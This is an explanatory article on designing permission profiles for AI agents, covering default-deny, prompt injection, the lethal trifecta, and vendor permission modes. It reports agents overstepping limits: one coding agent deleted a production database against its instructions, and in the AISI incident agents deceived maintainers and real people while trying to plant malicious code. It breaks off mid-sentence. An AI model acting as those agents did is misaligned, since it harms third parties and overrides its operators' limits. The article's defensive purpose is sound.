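# Permission profiles for AI agents in different kinds of work

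## What is a permission profile, and what does it control?

A permission profile is a named, reusable set of rules that defines what an AI agent may read, change, run and connect to when doing one kind of work. An agent with access to a company's files, servers and accounts can make mistakes that have real effects. The profile limits those effects, whatever the agent's model produces.

Suppose a company uses one agent for two jobs. On Monday, the agent tests the company's network for weaknesses, much as an attacker would, so that staff can fix them before a real attacker finds them. On Tuesday, it watches the server logs, which record who connected and what they did, and reports anything odd. The two jobs need different rules, even though the model is the same.

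In a security test, the agent must run intrusive programs against a few machines and may need to change things on them. "Run any command on these six servers" is a reasonable rule for this work because the servers' owner has agreed to the test. Security testers call the agreed list of machines the authorised scope. Under the same rule, a log-watching agent, which only needs to read, could shut down all six servers because it misread a log entry. A log watcher is of little use, however, unless it can read records from nearly every machine, including payroll and mail. A tester with that permission could read far beyond the systems whose owner agreed to the test.

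| | Testing the network | Watching the logs |
|---|---|---|
| Read | The listed targets | Nearly everything |
| Change | Almost anything on the listed targets | Alerts and tickets only |
| Run | Intrusive testing tools | Search and query tools |
| Connect to | The listed targets | The log stores and the alerting system |

Each column is a rough profile. The log watcher's profile is "read-mostly", meaning the agent may read widely but make only a short list of changes.

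### Agents, tool calls and permissions

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) uses the programmer Simon Willison's definition of an agent as a language model that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". Software around the model, called the harness, sends it the goal and a description of the available tools. The model replies with text that can include a tool call, which is a structured request to read a file, run a command, query a service or send something. The harness carries out the request, adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model. The cycle repeats until the task is complete or the agent reaches a limit on steps.

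The model only produces text. Nothing in the company's systems changes until the harness acts on a tool call, so that is the natural place for a permission check. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) argues that every tool call needs its own decision, including low-risk reads. It separates authentication, which establishes who is making a request, from authorisation, which determines whether that party may do what it requests. An agent with a valid login can still lack authority for a particular action.

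A permission is the right to perform one kind of operation on one resource, such as reading the mail server's logs. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) writes a permission as a pair of operation and resource. It defines an agent's effective authority as the set of all pairs whose operation the agent can perform on the resource at a given moment, directly or through any credential or tool server within its reach. If a profile lists three files and one of them contains a password, the agent's effective authority includes everything the password opens.

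When a tool call arrives, the harness checks it against the profile, then allows it, denies it, or asks, which means pausing the action until a person approves or refuses it. Commercial products already use similar schemes. The documentation for Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, defines allow, ask and deny rules, and OpenAI's *Permissions* page for its Codex agent defines a profile as a named policy that combines file rules with network rules. Lecture slides from UT Austin treat what the agent can touch and when it must ask as separate questions that any such system has to answer.

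### What happens when no rule applies

Nobody can foresee every request an agent will make, so a profile needs a default for requests that no rule covers. The harness refuses these requests under default-deny and permits them under default-allow.

The argument for default-deny dates from 1975, when Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* listed eight design principles for protecting stored information. Two of them apply directly to permission profiles. Least privilege holds that every program and user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. Its main purpose is to limit the damage from an accident or error, but it also leaves fewer programs to examine after a misuse. Fail-safe defaults holds that a system should deny access by default and grant it only under specified conditions.

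Saltzer and Schroeder reason that a mistake in rules that grant access tends to end in a refusal, which people detect quickly, while a mistake in rules that exclude access tends to end in permission, which may go unnoticed. For example, whoever writes the log watcher's profile might forget the backup server. Under default-deny, the harness refuses when the agent tries to read that server's logs, and somebody notices the gap in the day's report and adds a line to the profile. Under default-allow, the agent may do anything on that server, including delete the backups, and ordinary work would never reveal the mistake.

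An under-grant is a permission that the task needs but the profile withholds, and an over-grant is one that the profile gives but the task doesn't need. People notice under-grants because work stops, but over-grants can remain indefinitely and are very common. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's analysis in which accounts on cloud platforms used only 1% of their permissions, and a study of 447,000 automated workflows on the code-hosting site GitHub in which 99.8% had more privileges than they needed.

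Agents weaken one part of the 1975 argument. Saltzer and Schroeder counted a refusal as a safe outcome, and for a conventional program it usually is, since the program stops or reports an error. An agent may well try something else. Baracaldo (2026), in *From Alignment to Access Control*, notes that even a missing file or an error page can lead an agent into unauthorised reconnaissance or attempts to subvert access control. Default-deny therefore protects only where the system checks access. A third principle from the same list, complete mediation, requires the system to check every access to every object, so it is more important for agents than for most software.

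### Why agents strain older access control

Access control for people and ordinary programs assumes that an administrator roughly knows in advance who will do what. A payroll program, for example, makes much the same requests every month. An agent picks its own steps, which may differ between runs of the same task. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026), a survey of 21 proposed permission systems, lists three properties that make agents harder to govern than earlier software: they are nondeterministic, their range of possible actions is open-ended, and they cannot reliably separate instructions from data.

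The tasks vary too. Parkinson and colleagues give the example of a coding assistant that connects to GitHub with a broad access token. The user asks for a summary of the open issues in one repository (a project's store of code), which takes two read-only tools. The token gives the assistant roughly 40 tools, including 16 that can make changes, and they work on any repository open to that user. A narrower token would be enough for this task, but the user's next request is to repair a failing build, which requires writing code, and the one after may involve a different repository. Any fixed set of permissions that covers all three tasks gives each one more access than it needs. The company also can't count on the agent to choose the tool with the least privilege necessary. In a test of 544 scenarios cited in the same paper, 6 of 11 agents chose a tool with more privilege than necessary in over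 30% of cases.

Mobile phones are the nearest familiar comparison, but *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) explains why neither of the ways phone users grant permissions works well for agents. Users grant some permissions at installation, by approving a list of what the app will need. This works if the needs are known beforehand, but an agent's needs often emerge only during the task. Users grant other permissions when prompted during use, as when a map app first needs the phone's location. This works if an app makes only a few requests, but an agent booking a flight may need dates, a passport number, a home address and a credit card within a minute, and a user who must approve each item loses most of the benefit of automation. Too many prompts also make people careless. Michael and Roesner cite earlier research in which overwhelmed users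 gave away more than they should have.

Sources disagree about how much of this is new. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from an industry body of large AI developers, describes a new class of security challenges that existing frameworks did not anticipate. Pirch and colleagues examined four widely used agents and concluded that well-established techniques from operating systems could mitigate many of the weaknesses they found. Surapani and colleagues hold that none of the underlying principles is new and that the difficulty comes from the combination of problems. The older principles do seem to still apply, but writing down a program's needs once and never revising them does not work for agents.

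### Prompt injection and dangerous combinations

Michael and Roesner's third property, the mixing of instructions with data, has the largest consequences for a profile. A language model receives its user's request, the web page it has just opened and the email it has just read as one sequence of text. In a prompt injection, someone places text in material such as a web page or email to make the agent follow their instructions. Willison (2025) explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that he coined the term and named it after SQL injection, an older attack on databases with the same root cause. He distinguishes it from jailbreaking, in which the person using a model tricks it into producing something its maker forbids. The user may be innocent in a prompt injection, because a stranger wrote the text that the agent acts on with the user's permissions. Surapani and colleagues therefore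 treat prompt injection as a failure of authorisation, in which untrusted content is given authority that belongs to the user.

No known method reliably prevents prompt injection. Willison dismisses products that advertise a 95% detection rate, which he considers a failing grade in web security. He advises looking at what the agent can access and do. An attacker can easily steal data when an agent has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally, a combination he calls the "lethal trifecta". An email assistant has all three from the start, because the inbox is private, anyone can write to it, and the assistant can send replies.

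Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turned the observation into a design rule. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of the following properties:

- it processes untrustworthy inputs
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- it can change state or communicate externally

If the job needs all three, the agent should not run on its own, and a person must approve its actions or some other reliable check must be in place. Meta describes three ways for the email assistant to comply. It can read mail only from trusted senders, it can work in a test environment with no private data, or it can send messages only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. Meta's last property is wider than Willison's because it covers making changes as well as sending data out. The wider version seems better for writing profiles, because an agent with no route to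 the internet can still wipe a disk.

The rule is also a reason to consider an agent's whole profile. Parkinson and colleagues point out that the trifecta depends on what an agent holds in combination, so a harness that judges each tool call in isolation can approve every step and still miss the danger. An agent that reads a confidential file and then loses access to it still has the contents in its context, so they would treat the agent as having access to confidential data until the session ends.

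The rule gives the two jobs different profiles. The log watcher has to read private data and text sent by outsiders, so its profile must strictly limit changes and outgoing messages. The network tester must act on its targets and read whatever they send back, so its profile should block access to the company's private data. Meta takes much the same approach with a web research assistant, running its browser in a restrictive sandbox (an isolated environment) with no saved logins.

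Meta acknowledges that the Rule of Two does not address an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges, and that a design that follows the rule can still fail if a user confirms a warning without reading it. Meta presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege.

### Instructions and enforcement

Telling an agent not to do something may not stop it. *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026) reports that PocketOS, a software company, had instructed its coding agent not to run destructive or irreversible commands unless someone explicitly asked for them. During a routine task in a staging environment, where developers try out changes, the agent ran into a credential that did not match and responded by deleting a storage volume that held the company's production database and the backups. eWeek's *Claude Wiped a Database in 9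 Seconds After ‘Guessing Instead Of Verifying’* (2026) adds that the agent had found an access token in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token for routine work and did not realise that it also gave access to production. This was an over-grant, and there was also no ask rule requiring a person to confirm the deletion.

Baracaldo calls this kind of safeguard "Pretty Please" enforcement because it relies solely on the model to uphold the rule meant to restrain it. Training can make a model more dependable, but according to Baracaldo, no method yet guarantees that it will follow the rule. Pirch and colleagues make the same point by comparing the model to an untrusted computer user and the harness to the kernel, the core of an operating system, which checks requests instead of relying on users to behave. Security advice in a prompt file doesn't provide this kind of enforcement, since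 later text can override it. Similarly, according to Anthropic's documentation, prompt instructions shape what Claude tries to do, while Claude Code, the harness, enforces the permission rules.

An agent can also break a rule without ignoring any instruction if it lacks the facts needed to apply the rule. Wu and Gong (2026), in *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*, gave five models 60 office requests that would break company policy if carried out. In one, a user asks the agent to share an onboarding folder with a new engineer, and the folder contains a file restricted to personnel staff and management. Each model broke policy in 54 to 59 of the 60 cases. The experiment kept all policy information out of the tools' output, and nothing visible in the folder marked the file as restricted. Even with an instruction in its prompt to respect company policy, the agent would not have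 known which file to leave out.

A check outside the model also needs those facts. In the same study, a filter that looked only at content judged 68.8% of cases correctly, compared with 93.0% for a checker that could consult the company's records of who may see what. Some rules have to stay in the prompt. Baracaldo observes that hard enforcement depends on a concrete definition, and that vaguer standards of conduct have to rely on softer methods. For example, "Never write to the production database" can go straight into a profile, but somebody must work out which operations on which files "Take care with customer data" rules out before a profile can include it.

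## How is a profile written and enforced?

Software can check a restriction once someone has written it as a rule about particular operations on particular resources. For example, the settings file for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has an entry called a permission profile. The feature is in beta, and OpenAI warns that it may change.

### Codex's permission profiles

Codex has three built-in profiles. Under `:read-only`, the commands that the agent runs on the user's computer can read files but not change them. The `:workspace` profile also lets those commands write in the workspace (the session's project folders) and in the system's temporary folders. `:danger-full-access` removes all local limits, and OpenAI recommends it only for people who intend to allow such broad access.

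Anyone who needs something in between can define a profile under a new name. Its file rules give each path one of three values:

- `read` lets commands open files and list folders.
- `write` also lets them create, change, rename and delete files.
- `deny` blocks both reading and writing.

A path can be one folder or a pattern such as `**/*.env`, which covers every file ending in `.env` at any depth. This pattern is useful because developers often keep passwords and access keys in such files. Codex also has shorthand names for common areas, such as `:minimal` for the system files that ordinary developer tools need and `:root` for the whole disk.

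When two rules cover the same file, the rule with the more specific path applies. If both name the same path, `deny` overrides `write` and `write` overrides `read`. The person writing the profile can therefore open a broad area and then list the exceptions, for example by making a project folder writable, one settings folder inside it read-only, and the project's `.env` files unreadable.

Network access is off unless the profile turns it on. Turning it on without naming any domains gives commands full network access, so OpenAI advises most authors to add a domain list. Codex then permits only the domains marked `allow`, and a `deny` entry overrides an `allow` entry. Addresses on the user's own machine or private network stay blocked unless the profile lists them. UT Austin's slides, which use the older settings that profiles replace, turn the network on for students because software installations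 fail without it. OpenAI's internal network policy allows expected destinations, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar domains.

A new profile can use the `extends` setting to inherit an existing profile's rules, so its author writes only the differences. The parent can be `:read-only`, `:workspace` or another named profile, but Codex does not allow `:danger-full-access` as a parent. OpenAI recommends extending a built-in profile rather than starting from nothing, because the new profile then inherits the built-in protections. One of these keeps the workspace's `.codex` folder read-only. According to OpenAI's sample configuration, that folder can hold the project's Codex settings, so an agent that could write there might change the rules for later sessions.

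An administrator can also restrict which profiles people can choose. If the company's managed settings include an `allowed_permission_profiles` list, Codex rejects any profile not on it, including built-in ones.

Codex can combine entries from several files under one profile name, so the name alone doesn't fully determine what a profile contains. In OpenAI's example, the organisation's file gives a profile called `server` one project folder, a user's own file adds a second, and the agent gets both. Limits that users must not loosen belong in a separate requirements file. An older version of OpenAI's *Managed configuration*, which predates the list of permitted profiles, describes two kinds of limit. Administrators can deny reading of particular paths, and they can write rules that forbid a command or require approval for it. These rules cannot grant permissions.

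When a company moves from the older settings to profiles, the old `sandbox_mode` entry may remain in a settings file. If any file that Codex loads still contains it, Codex follows the old settings and ignores the default profile, unless an administrator's list of permitted profiles is in force.

### Five requests through two profiles

OpenAI's documentation uses a custom profile called `project-edit` as its running example. The fullest version lets commands write in the project folders but denies them the `.env` files there. It turns the network on for OpenAI's programming interface at `api.openai.com` and for several GitHub addresses. Here is how five requests fare under that profile and under the built-in `:read-only`:

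| Request | `:read-only` | `project-edit` |
|---|---|---|
| Read source code in the project | Yes | Yes |
| Read a `.env` file in the project | Yes | No, a `deny` rule covers it |
| Edit a source file in the project | No | Yes |
| Contact `api.openai.com` | No, the network is off | Yes, the profile lists it |
| Contact an unknown domain | No, the network is off | No, the profile does not list it |

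The `:read-only` profile in the second row limits changes, but the documentation mentions no exception that keeps secrets from being read. Codex generally allows broad read access, and OpenAI's account of building its Windows sandbox describes a default mode that can read files almost anywhere. With the network off, a command can't send the password out directly, but the password is now in the agent's context, and the agent may have other ways to communicate. A user who wants to limit changes and also protect the password can extend `:read-only` and add the `.env` rule.

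An action marked "no" in the table may still be allowed if the user approves it. Codex has a separate approval setting that determines whether the agent may ask to go beyond the profile. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that Codex asks before it edits files outside the workspace or runs commands that need the network. If the user has set approvals to `never`, the agent can't ask, and these actions stay blocked.

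The answers also depend on which version of `project-edit` a company has copied. A shorter version in the same documentation extends `:workspace` and permits only `api.openai.com`, so a request to GitHub would fail. Another version turns the network off. Because profiles with the same name can have different rules, an auditor has to read the rules in force to know what an agent can do.

### Claude Code's permission modes

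Anthropic's Claude Code organises its settings mainly around when the agent must ask. The user picks a permission mode for the session, and the mode determines what the agent can do without a prompt. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes six:

| Mode | What runs without asking | Best for |
|---|---|---|
| Manual (`default`) | File reads in the working folders and some other actions that need no approval | Sensitive work, unfamiliar code |
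| `acceptEdits` | Reads, file edits and common file commands, such as moving or copying | Code that the user is reviewing along the way |
| `plan` | Reads, plus commands that a classifier approves if auto mode is available | Exploring code before changing it |
| `auto` | Everything, with background safety checks | Long tasks, fewer prompts |
| `dontAsk` | File reads in the working folders and pre-approved tools | Locked-down automated jobs and scripts |
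| `bypassPermissions` | Everything | Isolated containers and virtual machines only |

The classifier is a second model that reviews actions in the user's place. Since version 2.1.283, interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor start in `auto` mode, which Anthropic recommends for reducing prompt fatigue. The `dontAsk` mode suits unattended jobs because Claude Code refuses any action that would otherwise prompt the user.

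A mode sets the baseline, and users can add rules that allow, deny or ask about particular tools. Deny and ask rules apply in every mode, including `bypassPermissions`, with a minor exception to deny rules for the tool that ends a conversation. Allow rules have no effect in `bypassPermissions` because everything they could permit already runs. Claude Code also won't automatically approve a command that it recognises as deleting a critical folder, although users of `bypassPermissions` can turn off the resulting prompt.

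Claude Code modes and Codex profiles work somewhat differently. If the agent tries to edit a file under Codex's `:read-only` profile, the operating system blocks the command. In Claude Code's Manual mode, the agent waits for the user, who may well approve the edit. Claude Code's `bypassPermissions` mode sets almost no limits itself, which is presumably why Anthropic recommends it only inside a container or virtual machine that restricts the agent.

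### Docker's safety modes

Docker, a company best known for software that runs programs in isolated containers, sorts tool calls by their likely effect. As Docker's *Permissions* page explains, its agent software labels each call safe, destructive or unknown. Safe calls include harmless commands such as listing a folder, and tools marked as read-only. Destructive calls include commands that delete whole folders, and tools marked as destructive. If no rule settles the matter, the session's safety mode does:

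| Mode | Safe | Destructive | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| `strict` | Ask | Ask | Ask |
| `balanced` | Allow | Ask | Ask |
| `restricted` | Allow | Deny | Deny |
| `autonomous` | Allow | Allow | Allow |

The last two columns are identical, so in every mode Docker treats a call it can't classify as if it were destructive. This applies Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults to effects. Like `dontAsk`, the `restricted` mode is for unattended work.

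Rules should name effects as well as tools. A single tool, such as a command line, can read, delete or send data, and several different tools can delete the same file.

The accuracy of a tool's labels depends on the information behind them, which for many tools comes from the tool's maker. OpenAI's Codex requires approval for any app tool marked as destructive, even if it is also marked as read-only, but this doesn't help with a destructive tool marked only as read-only. Surapani and colleagues include tool providers that misdescribe their products among the threats an authorisation system has to handle. A company would be sensible to check the labels on third-party tools before relying on them.

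### When two rules conflict

In Codex, a profile can block a folder and still permit a subfolder inside it, because the rule with the more specific path takes precedence. One of OpenAI's examples denies access to the user's Documents folder but makes a single subfolder writable.

In Claude Code, a deny rule holds in every mode, so switching modes would not restore access to the subfolder. Docker also keeps a user's deny rules when it merges the user's general rules with those in an agent's file. If the user denies every command that starts with `sudo`, which runs commands with administrator rights, the agent's file cannot make an exception for a routine software update.

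Amazon Quick, a workplace AI service from Amazon Web Services (AWS), by contrast lets a more specific profile override a broader one. Its profiles control which features a person may use, including chat agents and automated flows, so they are coarser than rules on single tool calls. An administrator can assign a profile to a user, a role or the whole account. According to AWS's *Deny by Default*, Quick applies only the most specific profile it finds and does not combine it with the others. In AWS's example, the account's profile denies all AI features, people in the Author role get three of them, and one data scientist has a profile with no restrictions and can therefore use them all.

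Letting the more specific rule take precedence makes exceptions easy, but a company that relies on this for its most important limits has to check every exception. Those limits are safer if denials take precedence, though each justified exception then requires some awkward rewriting. Codex's combination of the two seems the most workable. Rules for more specific paths take precedence within a profile, but users can't weaken an administrator's ban on reading a path, and the most restrictive command rule applies.

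Ask rules produce subtler conflicts. Docker checks deny rules first, then allow rules, then ask rules. Suppose a profile allows all commands that begin with `git`, the standard tool for managing code, but asks about `git push`, which publishes code. The agent can then publish without asking, because the allow rule applies first. Docker's documentation tells authors to avoid this by narrowing the allow rule. The user's chosen mode also overrides ask rules in an agent's own file, unless that mode is `strict`, because Docker treats those rules as advice from the agent's author. In Claude Code, no mode overrides an ask rule. A team that copied its rules from one product to the other could lose a safeguard without noticing.

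### Capabilities that arrive later

Software vendors add features all the time, and a profile's author can't have considered one that didn't exist. What happens next depends on the default, and a single product may have more than one:

| What is new | What happens if nobody changes the rules |
|---|---|
| A built-in profile in Codex | Codex refuses it if the administrator has a list of permitted profiles |
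| A tool server in Codex | Codex disables it if the administrator has a list of approved servers |
| A Codex feature with an administrator's on/off setting | Company policy permits it |
| A tool in Claude Code that needs approval | Manual mode asks, `auto` sends it to the classifier, `dontAsk` refuses it, and `bypassPermissions` runs it |
| A tool in Docker's agent software | Docker labels it and applies the safety mode |
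| A feature in Amazon Quick | Quick permits it, unless the profile restricts its category |

Amazon Quick's documentation, the most detailed, describes a finance team's profile that denies three AI features by name. When AWS releases another AI feature, everyone with that profile can use it immediately. To prevent this, the administrator sets the whole AI category to deny by default and lists the four features to allow. Quick checks a feature's category each time someone tries to use it, so it blocks everything else in the category, including features AWS adds later. At launch, only the AI category supports this setting.

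Administrators can easily undo the fix by accident. When they update a profile from the command line, Quick replaces the old version completely, so approving a single new feature without repeating the deny-by-default setting returns the profile to default-allow. AWS recommends testing these profiles on a development account first.

An agent's access can also grow without a new release. Surapani and colleagues call this tool-set drift, such as when an agent approved to read a calendar later gains access to email, files or payments. They argue that this, or a tool server changing the description of an existing tool, should require a fresh approval or a narrower scope, even though the agent's code hasn't changed. Rules that match tools by name pattern make drift more likely. For instance, Docker's documentation shows a rule that allows every tool whose name starts with `read_`, which would include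 any matching tool added later.

### Where the system enforces the rules

A system can enforce a profile in the harness, in a sandbox around the agent's commands, through the credentials the agent holds, or at the service that receives its requests. PocketOS, the company whose agent deleted its production database, could have used any of them. An ask rule in the harness could have paused the deletion. A sandbox could have hidden the unrelated file where the agent found the access token. A narrower token would not have worked on the production system. The hosting service could have required confirmation before deleting a volume.

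**The harness** checks each tool call before it runs but has much less information about what a program does after it starts. If the harness approves a command that runs a project's tests, the test script can then open files or contact servers without making another tool call. Docker acknowledges this kind of limit, describing its permissions as protection against accidental operations and advising against relying on them as a security boundary for untrusted agents.

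**The sandbox** blocks forbidden actions that the harness misses. The operating system starts each command with reduced rights, and every program the command starts has the same limits, as OpenAI explains for Codex. A test script therefore can't open a forbidden `.env` file, however the request is worded. Codex uses different operating-system features on macOS, Linux and Windows, and some of them can't enforce every combination of rules. If the rules for a command can't be enforced, Codex refuses to run it.

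Sandboxes have gaps, and OpenAI lists several. Codex's profiles govern commands on the user's machine, while connected apps, tool servers and browser control have separate settings. An agent whose profile turns the network off might therefore still be able to send a message through a connected email account, which would leave it with the external communication part of the lethal trifecta. A domain rule also doesn't check whether the permitted domain is trustworthy. Finally, the agent's changes to files remain after the sandbox closes, so if it edits a build script in a writable folder, a developer may later run that script with full rights.

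Most sandboxes come with a particular agent, but they don't have to. *External sandboxes for coding agents* (Willison, 2026) describes tools from the company Prime Radiant that send every command from the coding agents Claude Code, Codex or Pi into a separate Linux system, which can access only the folders and network hosts that the user allows. The three prototypes use different isolation software but the same protocols. A company could keep the same sandbox when it changes agents, without translating its rules into each vendor's format.

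**The credential** limits what the agent can do after its request leaves the machine. A token that can only read one repository can't delete another, even if both the harness and the sandbox let the request through. But most credentials are too coarse to limit an agent to a particular task. Surapani and colleagues point out that anyone who has a simple access key can use it, so the service can't tell the intended agent from another holder of the key. Newer tokens list permitted operations, but a permission such as `email.send` doesn't restrict who may receive the message or what it may say. The researchers conclude that no type of credential is sufficient alone.

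One improvement is to issue credentials only when an action needs them. The agent starts with an identity that proves little more than which program it is. When it proposes an action, the system checks the user, the policy and the request, then grants short-lived authority for it. Stolen or misused authority then expires quickly. This is difficult, according to the same review, because there is no widely adopted vocabulary for describing a human-approved task in a form the receiving service can enforce.

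**The receiving service**, such as a mail server or a database, can check a request no matter which agent, harness or computer produced it. It also has information that the others may lack, such as who owns a record. But it often lacks context. Surapani and colleagues note that it may receive only a generic key that doesn't identify the person the agent is working for. A database receives the same valid request to export customer records whether the request originated with the user or with a malicious web page.

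These checks have different gaps, so it makes sense to combine them. *Inside the Codex sandbox* (Bolin, 2026) describes OpenAI's approach as defence in depth, with the model's training as the foundation and protections in the harness on top. For agents that run continuously, OpenAI's *Securing persistent agents like OpenClaw at OpenAI* adds trusted control services, automatic review, a separate identity for the agent and monitoring. But several layers help little if they all depend on the same mistaken rule. If the company approves a domain by mistake, that domain will be allowed everywhere the company's list applies.

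When an enforcement layer fails, what Codex does depends on the layer. It refuses a command that its sandbox can't contain, but according to OpenAI's older guide, it is more lenient with requirements that administrators distribute through OpenAI's cloud service. Codex looks for a valid saved copy of these requirements and, if there is none, tries to download one. If the download fails, Codex continues without them. A company that can't accept this can install a requirements file on each machine, which Codex reads as a separate layer.

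### Five levels of narrowing

Most of the rules described so far control whether an operation can happen at all. A system can narrow an agent's permissions at several levels, and some are much finer. For the log-watching agent, five of them might work like this:

- **Tool list:** the agent has tools for searching logs and raising alerts, but no command line.
- **Invocation:** the system decides on each search separately, and might refuse one that has nothing to do with the current task.
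- **Argument:** a permitted search can cover only certain servers and the past 24 hours.
- **Data returned:** the results leave out passwords and salary figures that happen to be in the logs.
- **Delegation:** if the agent hands part of the work to a second agent, that agent gets only the permissions for its part.

The tool list is the simplest to control, since an agent can't misuse a tool that it doesn't have. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) treats the tools an agent can see as its standing authority, and argues that a system should reveal a high-risk tool only when the next step needs it and the agent is authorised to use it. This would also help with agents that pick a more powerful tool than the job requires. However, a tool list can only grant a whole tool or none of it, so an agent that needs the command line for one harmless job gets everything else the command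 line can do, unless a finer level restricts it.

Restricting a tool's arguments makes a powerful tool easier to control. Docker's rules, for example, can allow file edits in only one folder. *ToolMinimize* (2026) applies the idea to privacy, with a checker that intercepts each call after the agent has filled in the arguments and before the tool runs, to reduce the personal information the call exposes. A flight-search tool might need dates and cities, for instance, but not the passport number the agent also supplied. The checker requires no changes to the model or the tools, but it is most accurate when a tool's description marks the minimum necessary arguments. Without those marks, it relies on the distinction between required and optional fields, and a badly designed tool may require more than it needs.

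Filtering the returned data matters because an agent can't unread something. A log watcher may be allowed to open a log file without needing the password that a program wrote there by mistake. The file rules in Codex can't withhold only the password, since they permit or deny the whole file. It is better to filter in the service that holds the logs, which can remove the sensitive fields before it replies.

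Delegation is easy to overlook because one agent may start another without any person choosing the second agent's profile. Surapani and colleagues argue that authority should shrink with each delegation, so that an agent asked only to summarise some documents doesn't inherit permission to change them. Not all products do this by default. In Docker's agent software, sub-agents inherit the session's safety mode, so if the user has put the main agent in `autonomous` mode, its sub-agents run in that mode too. Anyone who wants tighter limits for them has to write those separately.

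## What should an agent doing offensive security work be allowed to do?

The network test in the opening example is a form of penetration testing, in which testers attack a system with its owner's permission. Before the test, the owner and the testers agree on rules of engagement, usually in writing. These specify the systems in scope, the dates and hours of the test, any techniques the owner rules out, and whom to call if something breaks.

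Nobody can plan an offensive security test in much detail. *Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a cycle in which testers look for openings, try them, and use whatever they gain to go further. A password found on one machine may open another whose owner never agreed to the test. The authorised scope often covers only part of a connected network, so testers have to keep checking that their next step is within scope.

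### Turning the rules of engagement into a profile

An operator who gives this work to an agent has to turn each rule into something that software can check. The result might look like this:

| Rule of engagement | Entry in the profile | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Test only these systems | Allow connections to the listed addresses and deny all others | A firewall outside the agent's sandbox |
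| Use any technique except those excluded | Allow all commands and tools on the targets, and deny or ask about the exclusions | The harness |
| Work only between these dates | Issue credentials that expire when the test ends | The service that issues them |
| Stop when the owner asks | Give staff one control that ends every run and cuts the network | A system the agent cannot reach |
| Keep a record | Log every action and every refusal | The harness, with storage the agent cannot edit |

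This profile is default-allow inside the listed range and default-deny everywhere else. Inside the range, a list of approved commands would cover only the attacks that somebody had already thought of. Trimming the tool list does a lot to restrain a log watcher but little here, because using the same scanning program can be legitimate or an intrusion depending only on the address it targets.

It makes sense to limit ask rules to the few actions that could interrupt the owner's business, such as restarting a live database, because an agent may run thousands of intrusive commands in a day. One practitioner told Yu and colleagues that their team had slowed its move to full automation because current models were aggressive and hard to control, especially where business continuity mattered.

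The profile blocks network traffic leaving the agent's environment (egress) unless it goes to a target. The operator can install the agent's tools beforehand or keep copies on an internal server, so the agent doesn't need to download them from the internet. Blocking egress protects the targets' owner as well as outsiders, because a successful test may well turn up private data, passwords and unrepaired weaknesses, and the block keeps the agent from sending these anywhere other than the targets.

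Each run should also have its own credentials. The operator can then cut off one agent without stopping the rest, and can see from the logs which agent did what. If the credentials expire when the test ends, nobody can use a forgotten account later.

dos Santos (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Models for Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses*, describes an open-source harness, NeuroSploit, that works much like this. A signed token records the permitted hosts, address ranges and web addresses, a ceiling on the agent's actions, the period of validity and the operator's identity. The harness checks every action against the token before running it. During a run, the token can narrow the scope but never widen it.

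NeuroSploit also logs every action, approval and refusal in a chain. Each entry *r* gets a fingerprint *h*, which the harness computes from the entry and the previous fingerprint:

*h*ᵢ = H(*r*ᵢ ‖ *h*ᵢ₋₁)

Here H is the hash function SHA-256, and ‖ means joining two pieces of data. If someone alters an old entry, its fingerprint and all later ones no longer match, so an auditor can detect the change. The paper's experiment covers how the harness evaluates the agent's findings and does not measure how well the token keeps an agent in scope.

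A firewall around the agent's own computer can't block traffic that the agent sends from a target machine it has taken over, because the only connection passing through the firewall is a permitted one to a permitted target. Working from compromised machines is a normal part of testing. In the network that Yu and colleagues built, only the outer zone was reachable from outside, and testers got into the internal networks through machines they had already compromised. The owner therefore also needs barriers inside the target network, between the systems in scope and the rest. That may be impractical on a live company network, and the operator then depends more on the harness to identify each command's destination correctly.

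### The AISI incident

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, ran offensive tests under a much wider profile. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the agents worked on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks, and had to solve challenges such as finding a protected piece of data. To compare a new range with an existing one, AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. Each agent worked in a virtual machine that isolated it from AISI's other systems.

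Each agent also had open access to the internet, because AISI wanted to measure what the models could do under the conditions a capable human attacker would have. For the same reason, AISI had switched off the filters that developers use to block misuse.

On 28 July, AISI's security monitoring picked up unusual data leaving one of the test systems. Staff found that an agent had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project. Within an hour of the alert they had ended every run and isolated the relevant machines. AISI then reviewed all 122 runs and found 19 actions outside the scope of the test:

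| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

The figure of nine runs for Mythos 5 also appears in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

A single agent took most of the actions in one sustained effort to get harmful code into public software, using false identities to deceive the software's maintainers. Agents also sent deceptive messages to real people, tried to influence other AI systems, and left material online that later agents found and used. A human maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm, but it adds that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that this depended on somebody being alert.

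No agent tried to break out of its sandbox or attack AISI's systems. The sandbox protected AISI, as intended, but the profile had no rule to protect anybody else. AISI had given agents internet access so that they could download tools, but copies on an internal server would have met most of that need. Granting more access than the work needs is a common mistake, but here the results were unusually serious. All 19 actions took place on the live internet, so a profile that denied egress would have blocked them all, provided that the barrier held.

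AISI attributes the behaviour to several causes:

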